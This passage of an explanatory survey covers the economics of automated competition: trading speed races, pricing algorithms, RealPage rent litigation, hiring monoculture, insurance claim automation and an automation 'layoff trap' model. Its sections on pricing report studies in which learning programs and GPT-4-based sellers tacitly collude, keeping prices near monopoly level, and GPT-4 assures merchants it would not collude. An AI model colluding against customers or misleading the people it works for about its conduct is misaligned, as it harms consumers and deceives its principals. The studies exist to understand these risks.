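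"Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading 'Arms Race'" estimates that about $5 billion a year is at stake across the world's stock markets, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion depending on how close together messages must be to count as a race. The global figure is less certain than the London one because it assumes that other exchanges resemble London in 2015. It also covers only shares, not futures, currencies or government bonds. These sums are what firms compete to win, and they don't show how much firms spend on competing.

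### Did automation make trading cheaper?

Trading firms argue that fast trading benefits the public. *The Need for (Trading) Speed* (Romero, 2015) summarises their reasons: it makes markets more efficient and makes it easier to find someone to trade with. The evidence supports much of this. Aquilina and colleagues acknowledge that trading became clearly cheaper overall as computers replaced people on trading floors. Most of the decline in costs came between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s.

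Other changes in those years also lowered costs, such as the American switch from pricing shares in sixteenths of a dollar to pricing them in cents. In 2003 the New York Stock Exchange began to update its best quoted prices automatically, which gave trading programs more current information. The exchange made this change at different times for different shares, and Terrence Hendershott, Charles Jones and Albert Menkveld used the differences in timing to isolate the effect of automation. They reported in 2011 that automated trading increased when a share joined the new system and that, for large companies, the gap between buying and selling prices narrowed. A program can revise thousands of offers as conditions change, so a market maker who uses one is less likely to leave an outdated offer open.

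That evidence supports automation, but not the speed race that came with it. Andriy Shkilko and Konstantin Sokolov used the weather to separate the two. Rain and snow between Chicago and New York disrupt microwave signals, so in bad weather the fastest traders briefly lose their advantage while trading remains automated. Trading costs fell at those times. Investors therefore seem to have gained a lot from automated market-making and then lost a little of that gain to the race. They could keep the full gain if exchanges collected orders over short intervals and processed each batch together, as Budish and colleagues proposed.

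### How programs can learn not to undercut each other

Price competition is a social dilemma for sellers, but it benefits customers. Economists who study pricing programs often use a simulated market in which two sellers offer similar products that each cost 1 to make. A standard formula calculates each seller's sales from both prices, and some customers buy nothing if prices are too high. The formula gives these profits per round for every 100 potential customers.

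| First seller's price | Second seller's price | First seller's profit | Second seller's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.47 | 1.47 | 22 | 22 |
| 1.92 | 1.92 | 34 | 34 |
| 1.66 | 1.92 | 41 | 20 |

If the sellers competed only once, both would charge 1.47, the Nash equilibrium. A monopolist who owned both firms would charge 1.92. If both sellers charge 1.92, either can gain about 7 by cutting its price to 1.66 while the other keeps its price the same. But in a market that continues, the other seller can respond. One round in which both charge 1.47 costs each of them more than 11, which is more than the price cut gained. So if each seller expects a price cut to start even a short price war, both may keep their prices high. Economists call this *tacit collusion* when the sellers have made no agreement.

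In 2020 Emilio Calvano and colleagues tested whether simple programs would reach this result by themselves. They used *Q-learning*, a method that improves by trial and error. Each program could choose among 15 prices and remembered both sellers' prices from the previous round, which gave 225 possible situations. For each combination of situation and price it stored an estimate, Q, of its future profits. After each round it adjusted the estimate it had just used:

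new Q = (1 − a) × old Q + a × (profit this round + d × best Q in the new situation)

Here a is the speed of learning and d is the weight on future profit, which was 0.95 in the main case. The programs tried prices at random at first and experimented less over time. They started with no information about rivals, demand or price wars, and they could not send messages.

The programs settled on prices well above the competitive level. In the main case, with two sellers, they captured about 85 per cent of the extra profit that a monopolist would have earned compared with competing sellers. That share fell to 64 per cent with three sellers and 56 per cent with four.

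Prices could have been high without collusion if the programs had not learned that undercutting pays. To test this, Calvano and colleagues waited for prices to settle, then forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other program cut its own price in the next round, and both then raised their prices back to the old level over several rounds. This punishment usually made the first cut unprofitable. When the researchers set the programs to put little weight on future profit, prices fell towards the competitive level, as expected if the threat of punishment had been keeping them high.

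### Is the learning too slow to matter?

The programs in the main case needed about 850,000 rounds to settle, which would take about eight years for a shop that changed its prices every five minutes, day and night. Arnoud den Boer and other critics doubted that any firm would accept such a long and expensive learning period, and a rival could exploit the program while it was learning. John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes found that prices were much lower when programs were designed to use the fact that a lower price brings more sales, instead of having to learn the effect of each price separately.

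Firms could train their software in simulations before using it, although a program trained in one market may not collude with an unfamiliar program in another. Collusion may also need less learning than Calvano's results suggest. In 2025 Eshwar Ram Arunachaleswaran and colleagues proved that near-monopoly prices can arise without any threats. In their model, one seller uses a common type of learning program, and the other picks the pricing policy that earns it the most against that program. Near-monopoly prices can arise even if this policy ignores what the first seller does. Banning programs from punishing price cuts would not prevent this.

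### What happened at German petrol stations

Stephanie Assad and colleagues looked for the effect in a real market, German petrol retail, where stations must report every price change to the authorities and pricing software became widely available in 2017. The researchers didn't know which stations had bought the software, so they looked for stations that suddenly changed their behaviour in several ways at about the same time, such as changing prices more often and reacting faster to rivals. Because stations that adopt software may differ from others in ways that also affect their profits, the researchers used adoption across a station's whole brand to predict whether that station would adopt.

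In a 2020 version of the study, adoption raised margins by 9 per cent on average, but only at stations that had competitors nearby. Where exactly two stations competed, margins didn't change if only one adopted, but rose by 28 per cent if both did. The final version, published in 2024, kept the main conclusion that in such small markets margins rise only when every station has adopted.

This pattern rules out lower costs or better judgment of demand as the explanation on their own, because stations without competitors should have benefited from those too. The increase also took about a year to appear, which fits gradual learning. But the researchers could not observe how the software set prices. It may have raised margins more simply, by matching every price cut so quickly that rivals saw no point in making one.

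Few other studies can separate the effect of software so well. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) cites research from 2026 which found that firms using AI for pricing raised their mark-ups faster than other firms, and that the share of pricing jobs that involve AI has grown more than tenfold since 2010. Firms with growing market power may be more likely to hire AI pricing specialists, so the link doesn't show that AI caused the increase in mark-ups.

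### Language models as shopkeepers

A company can use a language model to set prices without training it first, so the objection about slow learning does not apply. Fish and colleagues placed two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4 in the same simulated market that Calvano had used. Each copy received the cost of its product, the prices and its own sales and profits from up to 100 earlier rounds, and the notes it had written in the previous round. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, and did not mention collusion or that the competitor was also a program.

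The researchers compared two versions of the instructions, running each 21 times for 300 rounds. One version repeated that the model should not undermine profit. The other told it to try risky options and said that pricing below the competitor usually sells more. Prices were above the competitive level with both versions. With the first, profits came close to those of a monopolist, and some prices were higher than a monopolist would charge. In February 2026 the researchers retested the first version with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released two months earlier.

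| | Average price | Average profit per seller |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive equilibrium | 1.47 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4, told that lower prices sell more | 1.69 | 28.6 |
| GPT-5.2, told not to undermine profit | 1.79 | 27.2 |
| Monopoly | 1.92 | 33.8 |

The newer model was more capable but still charged prices well above the competitive level. GPT-4's prices also stayed above that level when demand changed randomly or products differed in quality. Its prices barely changed when it was told to prefer early profits to later ones, even though this should make a price war less of a deterrent. It also mentioned price wars in its notes more often than before.

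To find out why prices stayed high, Fish and colleagues returned to early rounds and replaced the model's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The model's next price rose by about 5 per cent of a monopolist's mark-up. A sentence about undercutting the competitor lowered it by about the same amount. The notes therefore influenced the prices the model set.

The evidence that rivals actually punished price cuts is weaker. With the instructions that produced the highest prices, a seller that cut its price by 10 cents could expect its rival to cut by about 1 cent in the next round, and by about 2 cents eventually if the first seller kept its price down. With that response, a seller that moved from 1.92 to 1.66 and stayed there would earn about 39 a round instead of 34. These estimates come from ordinary price movements, and a deep cut might provoke a harsher response, but they suggest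 that the models held back from price cuts that might not have started a price war.

The high prices might not last. When Fish and colleagues had sellers with the two different versions of the instructions compete, both still charged more than the competitive price, but the one whose instructions mentioned undercutting earned more. If more profitable sellers grow faster, selection would favour the more aggressive instructions as long as they face passive ones. Owners who notice that a rival is taking their customers can also rewrite their instructions. High margins also attract new sellers, but the experiments did not allow any to enter.

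The simulated market is also much simpler than most real ones, and it lasts only 300 rounds. Still, Fish and colleagues name Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Xianyu, a large Chinese marketplace for second-hand goods, among the companies that have adopted generative AI for pricing. The models in the simulation could communicate only through prices. Those in a 2026 experiment by the company Andon Labs could communicate in other ways, and they used the opportunity to collude.

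Other experiments have found different ways for software to reduce competition. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which language models selling several products divided the market, each concentrating on some of the products. It also cites 2026 work by Affonso in which a platform and its sellers separately learned to exploit the biases of shopping assistants in complementary ways, and consumers lost out although nobody had agreed on anything.

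A merchant may not know this is happening. When Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, it said it would not. Two honest merchants could each ask that question, accept the answer and still end up charging close to the monopoly price.

### The landlords who shared a vendor

The best-known court cases about pricing software concern a different practice, the use of competitors' private data to recommend prices. RealPage, a Texas company, sells landlords software that recommends a rent for each flat. Landlords who used it also supplied private data about their own buildings, such as the rents tenants had actually agreed to pay. The software based its recommendations on data from many landlords, including direct competitors. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, reported on this in October 2022, and renters soon sued. The US Justice Department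 and several states sued in August 2024.

Pooling private data can weaken competition even if landlords never speak to each other. A landlord with empty flats normally worries that the building across the street is quietly offering a month's free rent. Such secret discounts tend to break up cartels, because members who suspect one another of cheating start to cheat too. If both landlords rely on software that uses the rents tenants actually pay, each has less reason to fear being undercut or to discount first.

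It is hard to establish how much tenants lost. Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim studied American apartment buildings and estimated that coordination through pricing software had raised rents by about $25 a month in the buildings that used it. They also found that these buildings raised rents more than others when the market was strong and lowered them more when it was weak. Part of the difference in rents between users and non-users may therefore come from better forecasting, which would be legal.

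The Justice Department's case against RealPage ended without a trial when a federal judge in North Carolina approved a settlement in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). RealPage did not have to admit wrongdoing, but agreed to stop using competitors' confidential data to calculate rents (WSOC-TV, *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active*). The terms the department announced in November 2025 still let the company train its models on private data at least a year old. *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns* (Perlman, 2026) reports that a group favouring stricter enforcement criticised the deal, and that the government insisted it fully resolved the problem.

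The renters' own lawsuit has produced the largest payments. In July 2026 their lawyers, Scott+Scott, Robins Kaplan and Hausfeld (2026), announced proposed settlements of $359.9 million for people who had rented in buildings covered by the software between October 2018 and November 2025. The landlords and other defendants who settled denied wrongdoing, and the court had not ruled on who was right. A federal judge in Tennessee gave final approval in October (Monterose, 2026, *Judge Gives Final OK To $360M In RealPage Class Deals*). Renters have until 29 January 2027 to claim.

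Some disputes continued outside these two cases. North Carolina's claims were still active when the Justice Department's settlement was approved. The state's attorney general alleged that landlords used RealPage to set rents for about a third of all one- and two-bedroom apartments in the Charlotte, Raleigh and Durham areas. Greystar, one of the country's largest landlords, had agreed in 2025 to pay $7 million to several states, and it also settled with Kentucky (Law360, *Greystar Settles Out Of Kentucky's RealPage Antitrust Case*). The District of Columbia reached deals worth $9.3 million with two other landlords (Law360, *DC Inks $9.3M Deals With 2 More Landlords In RealPage Case*). In November 2026, Strupp quoted a legal expert who said that the renters' settlement was "not the final word necessarily" on algorithmic pricing (*Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*).

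The experiments with separate programs pose a harder problem for the law. American law against price-fixing requires an agreement between competitors. In the RealPage cases, lawyers could point to contracts, a flow of private data and a company that had designed the system and could change it. Two merchants who separately ask a language model to maximise their profits leave no such evidence because they have agreed on nothing, though their customers may pay just as much extra.

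## What happens when many institutions screen people with similar systems?

Sellers who use the same language model can end up with similar prices without agreeing on anything. Employers who use the same screening software can also reject the same applicants. Researchers use the term *algorithmic monoculture* when many institutions rely on the same or similar decision systems, so that their errors coincide. The name comes from farming, where one disease can ruin a whole region's harvest if every field is planted with the same variety.

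The computer scientists Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that a shared system can do harm in ordinary conditions, even if it is more accurate than each employer's own judgement. The farming comparison misses this because it suggests that monoculture is dangerous only when something unusual happens.

### Two employers and three applicants

In one model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can have its own managers rank the applicants, or it can use software that gives every user the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked applicant who is still available.

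Suppose Asha would be worth 10 to either firm, Ben 2 and Carl nothing. A good ranking puts them in that order. A bad ranking puts Ben first, Carl second and Asha last. Each firm's managers produce a bad ranking 40 per cent of the time, independently of the other firm's managers. The software produces one only 20 per cent of the time.

If both firms rely on managers, Asha goes unhired only when both sets of managers underrate her, which happens 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 per cent, of the time. If both use the software, they get the same ranking, so she goes unhired whenever it underrates her, which is 20 per cent of the time. The table gives the average value of each firm's hire, with the first firm's number first.

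| | Second firm uses managers | Second firm uses software |
|---|---|---|
| **First firm uses managers** | 5.2, 5.2 | 4.8, 6.4 |
| **First firm uses software** | 6.4, 4.8 | 5.0, 5.0 |

Each firm hires better people on average with the software, whatever the other firm does, so using it is a dominant strategy. The result is a social dilemma in which both firms get 5.0 when they could have had 5.2. A firm that switches to the software gains from its accuracy, but if its rival already uses it, the two firms no longer have independent chances to notice Asha.

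### When sharing does no harm

In this example, the dilemma arises only if the software misses Asha between 16 and about 23 per cent of the time. If it misses her less than 16 per cent of the time, both firms are better off sharing it. If it misses her more than about 23 per cent of the time, a firm whose rival uses the software does better by keeping its managers.

The kind of mistake matters too. Suppose a bad ranking puts Carl first, followed by Asha and Ben. If the first firm to hire uses this ranking, it takes Carl, and the other firm then takes Asha whichever ranking it has. The firms get both Asha and Ben only if every ranking in use is good. Two independent rankings are less likely to meet that condition than one shared ranking of the same accuracy, so they do worse.

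Kleinberg and Raghavan's proof requires two conditions. When two equally accurate, independent rankings disagree about who is best, the first name on either list must be better, on average, than the second name on the same list. The firm that hires second must also do better when the first firm chose less accurately. Only some standard models of ranking errors satisfy both conditions. In the Plackett–Luce model, which builds a ranking by drawing candidates one at a time, with better candidates more likely to be drawn each time, sharing a ranking makes no difference.

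The losses in their examples are small. In one case with three candidates, the total value of the hires was about 4 per cent lower with the shared software. In another, with three firms and four candidates, each firm's average fell from 0.552 to 0.551. Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, proved that firms choosing freely among ranking systems get at least half the greatest possible total value. Their proof assumes that no hire has negative value and that each system is more likely to put two candidates in the right order than the wrong one. This guarantee still allows a loss of up to half. According to *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), firms can reduce the loss by using a shared ranking strategically instead of simply following it.

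All of this assumes the software is more accurate than the managers, which isn't always true of language models. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, 2026) found that many models could not consistently pick the résumé of the better-qualified candidate. In *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), four models compared pairs of résumés, and all four chose the stronger one more often when it came second. Two chose the weaker résumé more than half the time when the stronger one came first. Firms that adopt such a system because respected firms have it may be making a mistake, and any one of them could do better by dropping it.

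### Do the same people get rejected everywhere?

Asha's case suggests a different worry, that a shared system will shut some people out of work altogether. Raghavan and the philosopher Brian Hedden later argued against part of this worry in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026). They point out that if the number of jobs is fixed, a shared system changes who goes without a job but not how many people do. In the example, one of the three applicants goes unhired under any system.

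That count covers only a single round of hiring, though. If people look for work repeatedly and the system stays the same, it may reject the same person each time, whereas independent errors would spread the rejections across different people. Hedden and Raghavan themselves think the most compelling objection concerns learning. If nobody hires the people whom a shared system underrates, nobody finds out that it was wrong. In their simulations, groups that learned separately were collectively better at discovering which of two options was best.

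*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence from real employers. It uses records of 4.2 million applications to 156 employers from late 2018 to 2022. All the employers used pymetrics, a company that assessed applicants with online games meant to measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each job, pymetrics trained a model to pick out people who played like the employer's current staff. On average, the models recommended against 42 per cent of applications, and employers were unlikely to consider those further.

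Of the people who applied for ten jobs, 4 per cent got a negative recommendation for every one. If each application had an independent 42 per cent chance of failing, only about one person in 6,000 would have failed all ten. That comparison is crude because some jobs are more selective than others, but the researchers' baseline also predicted fewer complete rejections than they found. One reason is that pymetrics stored an applicant's game results for 330 days and reused them, so one bad session could count against someone at several companies.

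The excess doesn't show that the rejections were mistaken. Someone unsuited to one job may be unsuited to similar ones, and the study did not test whether the games predict how well people work. Bommasani and colleagues also analysed an earlier experiment, in which other researchers had sent 83,000 applications from fictitious people to 108 large American firms, and found about as many complete rejections as independent decisions would produce. But those applicants had broadly similar qualifications, which gave employers less reason to agree about them.

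When Bommasani and colleagues ran every applicant through every pymetrics model, each applicant got at least one positive recommendation, though the rejected applicants would have had to search more widely to find theirs. Applicants would need to send 25 applications to bring their chance of being rejected everywhere below 0.1 per cent, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

The records also showed racial disparities that were not visible in the overall averages. About 26 per cent of Black applicants' applications went to jobs where the model selected Black applicants at less than four-fifths of the rate of the most successful group. American regulators treat a rate below that threshold as a sign of possible discrimination.

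### Do competing companies' models make the same mistakes?

One company built all the models in the pymetrics study. But even employers who buy language models from competing companies may not get independent opinions, because those models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a second collection, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company shared more of their errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

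The overlap can be greater in a specialised subject. On questions about Colombian law, models that answered wrongly chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). On 98 per cent of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but a majority vote among them scored only 84 per cent, while the best single model scored 90.5 per cent.

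Some of this agreement comes from the questions, because a tempting wrong answer attracts people as well as software. Random picking is therefore too low a baseline. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) adjusts for this by estimating how attractive each wrong answer is to other models. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall exactly together. Some of that correlation may also come from the questions, because when an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster will have been wrong in the same direction.

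Buying from a different company sometimes reduces shared errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) had models judge which of two answers was better. Errors had a correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies, about the same as between versions of Google's Gemini, but only 0.07 between a leading model and one that anyone can download. On the 62 tasks in *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), Claude's and Gemini's errors had a correlation of only 0.12, while the average correlation within a cluster of other models was 0.90. Employers therefore can't tell whether two models will make the same errors just from knowing that different companies made them.

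Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring with real résumés. Each of 20 firms interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If all the firms used the same model, three-quarters of the applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a model picked at random from 20, about a fifth got none, though some of these applicants were presumably a poor fit for the job. If the firms had chosen applicants independently and at random, only 0.3 per cent would have got none. In another test, each firm could hire only one person. Firms made their best hires with the newest models, whose greater accuracy outweighed their lack of variety.

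Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, tested ten downloadable models for shared prejudice. The models chose between pairs of invented candidates, and a candidate counted as excluded if at least nine models usually chose the other one. The exclusion rate rose from 5.6 per cent with early versions of the models to 17.3 per cent after their makers had trained them further to be useful. Most of that increase probably reflects better judgement, since the trained models gave more weight to qualifications and one candidate in each pair had to lose. But candidates over 40 were excluded 20.1 per cent of the time, compared with 14.5 per cent for those under 40. That difference is harder to defend, because the researchers had changed only names and graduation dates.

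These tests of models don't follow real applicants from one employer to the next. Employers can give the same model different instructions and pass marks. Models also disagree more about résumés than the studies of shared errors might suggest. In *AutoScreen-FW* (2026), three language models reached different final judgements on 39 per cent of the résumés.

### Applications that software writes and software reads

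Applicants use language models too. The *New York Times* reported in June 2025 that applications through LinkedIn had risen by more than 45 per cent in a year, to about 11,000 a minute. AI may not be the only cause. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) notes that entry-level hiring has slowed, which gives people more reason to keep applying.

If everyone sends twice as many applications for the same number of jobs, nobody's chances improve, but employers have twice as much to read and so more reason to filter with software. If employers all used the same filter, applicants would have less reason to apply everywhere. In Kim and colleagues' simulations, applying to 30 firms instead of one made an applicant about seven times as likely to get a job when firms chose at random, but only about twice as likely when they all used the same model.

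Language models also make it harder for employers to learn anything from a well-written application. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studies Freelancer.com, a website where people bid for short-term work. Before language models arrived, employers there would pay considerably more for a worker whose application was tailored to the job, because tailoring took effort and good workers were more willing to make it. After language models arrived, employers would no longer pay considerably more for tailoring. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) examines the introduction of a tool that wrote cover letters for some workers on a large online labour platform. Workers with access sent more closely tailored letters, but the correlation between tailoring and getting a reply fell by 52 per cent, and employers began to rely more on work histories.

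Galdin and Silbert estimated what would happen if employers could learn nothing from written applications. In their model, the most able fifth of workers got hired 19 per cent less often than before, and the least able fifth 14 per cent more often, because employers had more trouble telling them apart. The simulation probably overstates the damage, since employers can turn to work histories, though relying on those may make it harder for newcomers to get their first job. Applicants also save the hours they used to spend writing letters, which benefits them even if the letters no longer help them compete.

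### Insurers against hospitals

American health insurers often require *prior authorization*, meaning that a doctor must get the insurer's approval before giving a treatment. After treatment, the hospital sends the insurer a claim. If the insurer denies it, the hospital or the patient can appeal. Each side can now automate its part of this process.

Stanford Law School's *When AI Algorithms Decide Whether Your Insurance Will Cover Your Care* cites a 2024 survey in which 84 per cent of 93 large insurers reported using AI for some purpose. In the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026), 68 per cent of companies selling individual policies reported using or exploring AI to approve prior authorizations, and 12 per cent to deny them. Patients are suing UnitedHealth, Cigna and Humana, alleging that software denied them care without human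 oversight, according to Healthcare Brew's *The AI arms race between insurers, providers has begun* (2025). Insurers accuse hospitals of using AI for "aggressive coding", or describing treatments in ways that bring higher payments, according to Becker's *Where payers stand in the ‘AI arms race’ with providers*.

HFMA, an association for health-care finance managers, cites an estimate by the company Premier that American hospitals and doctors spent more than $25 billion fighting claim denials in 2023, up 23 per cent in a year. They won 70 per cent of their appeals, so Premier considered nearly $18 billion of the cost potentially wasted. But the estimate doesn't separate the effect of AI from other causes. *AI Cannot Fix a Broken Claims Paradigm* (2026) cites inaccurate data, staff shortages and outdated technology as reasons for the rise in denials.

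Hospitals that automate their billing may gain only for a while. Industry leaders and officials brought together by the Peterson Health Technology Institute said that AI in billing and prior authorization is raising medical spending and that insurers are responding by cutting the rates they pay, according to TechTarget's summary of the institute's report. The report did not measure the effect. If they are right, a hospital without the software could do worst, because it would receive the lower rates without having billed for more. Hospitals would then have to automate to keep up, even if they gained nothing as a group.

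Automated appeals are different because they can correct mistakes. Suppose an insurer wrongly denies a hospital's $100 claim, and an appeal costs $120 in staff time. The hospital doesn't appeal, and the insurer keeps money it owes. If software cuts the cost of an appeal to $10, appealing is worthwhile as long as it succeeds more than one time in ten. The hospital can then recover what it is owed, and the insurer has less reason to deny such claims.

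Patients could gain even more from using AI to appeal denied claims. They appealed fewer than 1 per cent of denials in 2023, and insurers upheld their decision in 56 per cent of those appeals, according to figures from KFF, a health-policy research organisation, reproduced on the blog Awesome Capital (2026). Jennifer Oliva said in PBS's *How patients are using AI to fight back against denied insurance claims* that services now use AI to prepare an appeal for about $40 or $50. She expects insurers to respond by using more AI. If that only makes denials cheaper to issue, patients will have to pay for more appeals to get the care their policies already cover.

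## Can firms automate, or AI companies race, against their own interest?

A company that replaces staff with software saves their wages, but those people then have less to spend, including on what the company and its rivals sell. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) concluded in *The AI Layoff Trap* that competing firms that foresee this would still replace staff, even if they all lost profit as a result. Other researchers have argued similarly that AI companies may race to build systems they themselves consider dangerous.

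### Ten firms that employ their own customers

The model has N identical firms in one sector, and each decides what share of its tasks to give to AI. Automating a task saves the firm s, the wage minus the cost of the AI. It also reduces spending on the sector's products by ℓ, which is the pay the displaced worker doesn't recover multiplied by the fraction of income that workers spend in the sector. In the paper's illustration, the wage is 1 and AI costs 0.3, so s is 0.7. Displaced workers recover 30 per cent of their pay from new jobs or benefits, and workers spend half their income in the sector, so ℓ is 0.7 × 0.5, or 0.35.

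Because the firms share the sector's revenue equally, a firm that automates a task keeps the whole of s but bears only ℓ/N of the lost spending. Each further task is harder to automate than the last. Once a firm has automated a share α of its tasks, the next one costs an extra kα to integrate. The firm stops when this cost uses up its gain, which happens at a share of

(s − ℓ/N)/k

If the firms decided together, they would count the whole of ℓ and stop at (s − ℓ)/k.

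Suppose there are ten firms and k is 1. Each firm automates 66.5 per cent of its tasks, although each would earn the most if they all automated 35 per cent. The table shows how the profit of a firm with 1,000 jobs differs from what it would be if no firm automated, measured in units of one worker's pay.

| | The other nine automate 35% | The other nine automate 66.5% |
|---|---|---|
| **This firm automates 35%** | +61 | −38 |
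| **This firm automates 66.5%** | +111 | +12 |

Automating the larger share is each firm's dominant strategy, because it earns the firm about 50 more whatever the others do. But when all ten do so, each gains 12, compared with 61 if all had automated the smaller share. Workers' total pay falls by nearly half instead of a quarter.

The firms have the same problem as the herders, except that the resource they share is customers' spending instead of grass. More competitors again make it worse. A single firm would automate 35 per cent of its tasks, two firms would each automate 52.5 per cent, and a very large number of firms would each automate nearly 70 per cent.

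The ten firms still end up slightly better off than before AI arrived. They would end up worse off if AI cost 0.8 instead of 0.3 and integration cost nothing. Automating a task would then save a firm only 0.2, but its own share of the lost spending would be 0.035, so every firm would automate everything. The sector would lose 0.35 in revenue for each 0.2 it saved, leaving a firm with 1,000 jobs 150 worse off. Owners therefore stand to lose most from AI that is only slightly cheaper than people. If AI costs 0.3 and is very easy to integrate (k of 0.35 or less), the firms would choose to automate everything even if they decided together. Competition would then no longer push them to act against their shared interest, but workers would lose 70 per cent of their pay.

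Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also argue that the gap widens when AI produces more per task than a person does. A firm that automates more than its rivals then takes some of their sales, but when all the firms automate more, these gains cancel out, as in a positional arms race. The researchers acknowledge that their model's measure of welfare leaves out a benefit to customers, who get more goods for their money.

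### A tax on each automated task

Each firm automates too much because it ignores the spending its rivals lose as a result, so Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas propose taxing each automated task by that amount, ℓ(1 − 1/N). In the example, the tax is 0.315, which reduces the saving on a task from 0.7 to 0.385. The firm's own share of the lost spending reduces the saving further to 0.35, so the firm stops after automating 35 per cent of its tasks.

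Whether owners gain from the tax depends on who receives the revenue. A firm that automates 350 of its 1,000 jobs gains 61 before tax and pays 110 in tax. If the government returns the revenue to the firms in equal shares, each keeps the full 61. If it gives all the revenue to workers, who spend half of it in the sector, each firm gains only about 6, compared with 12 without the tax. Returning more than a tenth of the revenue to firms and giving the rest to workers would leave both groups better off than without the tax.

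A universal basic income, an equal payment to everyone, would not slow automation in this model, because it raises every firm's sales by the same amount however much the firm automates. All four numbers in the table would go up equally, and a firm would still earn 50 more by automating the larger share. A 30 per cent tax on profits would cut that gain to 35, but automating the larger share would still be more profitable.

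Payments that go only to displaced workers, such as wage insurance, do narrow the gap, but they do so by reducing the harm from automation rather than the amount of it. If workers recovered 60 per cent of their lost pay instead of 30, ℓ would fall to 0.2. The best joint level of automation would rise from 35 to 50 per cent, while firms would automate 68 per cent, slightly more than before.

Giving workers shares in their firms has little effect. Even if workers received all the profits, firms in the example would automate 63.6 per cent of their tasks, because most of the workers' extra spending would go to rival firms. An agreement among firms would do better, but only if nearly all of them joined and kept to it. If five of the ten firms acted as one, they would automate 52.5 per cent of their tasks. Each of the five could gain by leaving, and the others would find it hard to see how many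 tasks it had automated.

A tax authority has the same difficulty, though it can demand payroll records and contracts with AI suppliers. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) considers what governments could tax in practice, including data centres and companies' use of AI models, measured by the amount of text processed or the price paid. These are easier to measure than displaced jobs but a poor match for the tax in the model, because a hospital that uses AI to help its nurses would pay as much as one that uses it to replace them. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas add that if only one country taxed automation, firms might move the automated work abroad.

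### Where does the lost spending go?

The illustration assumes that workers spend half their income on the products of one sector, which is far too much for a single industry such as insurance. If they spent 2 per cent there, ten insurers would automate 69.9 per cent of their tasks and the best joint level would be 68.6 per cent, so the gap would hardly matter. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reply that layoffs in one sector reduce spending in all the others, so a model with one sector understates the damage. They are right that an insurer's former staff also stop buying cars and restaurant meals, but a model that includes those losses has to describe most of the economy, and we then need to know what happens to the money that firms save.

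The basic model assumes that owners spend none of their profits in the sector. Even if they spent half there, firms in the example would still automate 63.6 per cent. But the model leaves out investment by owners, which could replace much of the lost spending for as long as it continued, because the builders of a new data centre, for example, earn wages too. It also leaves out central banks, which can cut interest rates when spending falls.

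The model also holds wages constant at first. If wages fell, people would be cheaper relative to AI and firms would automate less. At a wage of 0.6, for example, firms would automate about 28 per cent of their tasks. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reply that lower wages would protect jobs only by making workers poorer, and that firms would still automate more than is best for them as a group.

The most important assumption is that displaced workers recover only part of their pay. If they recovered 90 per cent of it, the gap in the example would shrink from 31.5 percentage points to 4.5. If they moved into better-paid jobs, each firm's automation would bring its rivals extra customers and firms would automate too little. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas consider this unlikely because workers who lost their jobs in the past had large and lasting falls in earnings. They also write that extending the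 model would make the problem look larger, which is too sweeping because they had just said that workers recover more of their income over time as they retrain and new occupations appear.

Other economists have built models in which lost spending matters less or not at all. In *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026), wages adjust until everyone has work, so AI takes over tasks without reducing the number of people employed. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) also lets wages and interest rates adjust, and finds that automation lowers the income of low-skilled workers and raises that of high-skilled ones. The paper warns against attributing these results to a separate fall in demand. Automation can therefore do harm in ways unrelated to lost spending.

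*The Reverse Big Push* (2026) also links wages to sales, but in its model the most profitable way for a firm to use AI depends on how much other firms pay out in wages. Helping workers is more profitable if most firms keep their staff, because customers then have money to spend, while replacing workers is more profitable if most firms cut jobs. Firms could therefore avoid the trap if they expect each other to keep their staff. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, a firm automates the same amount whatever it expects its rivals to do.

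*The Capability Transfer* (2026) extends the original model by assuming that automation can erode workers' skills, which makes it harder for them to find new jobs. If all firms automate equally, this skill erosion changes neither the amount of automation nor the right tax. If some automate much more than others, the total loss is larger.

### Has it started?

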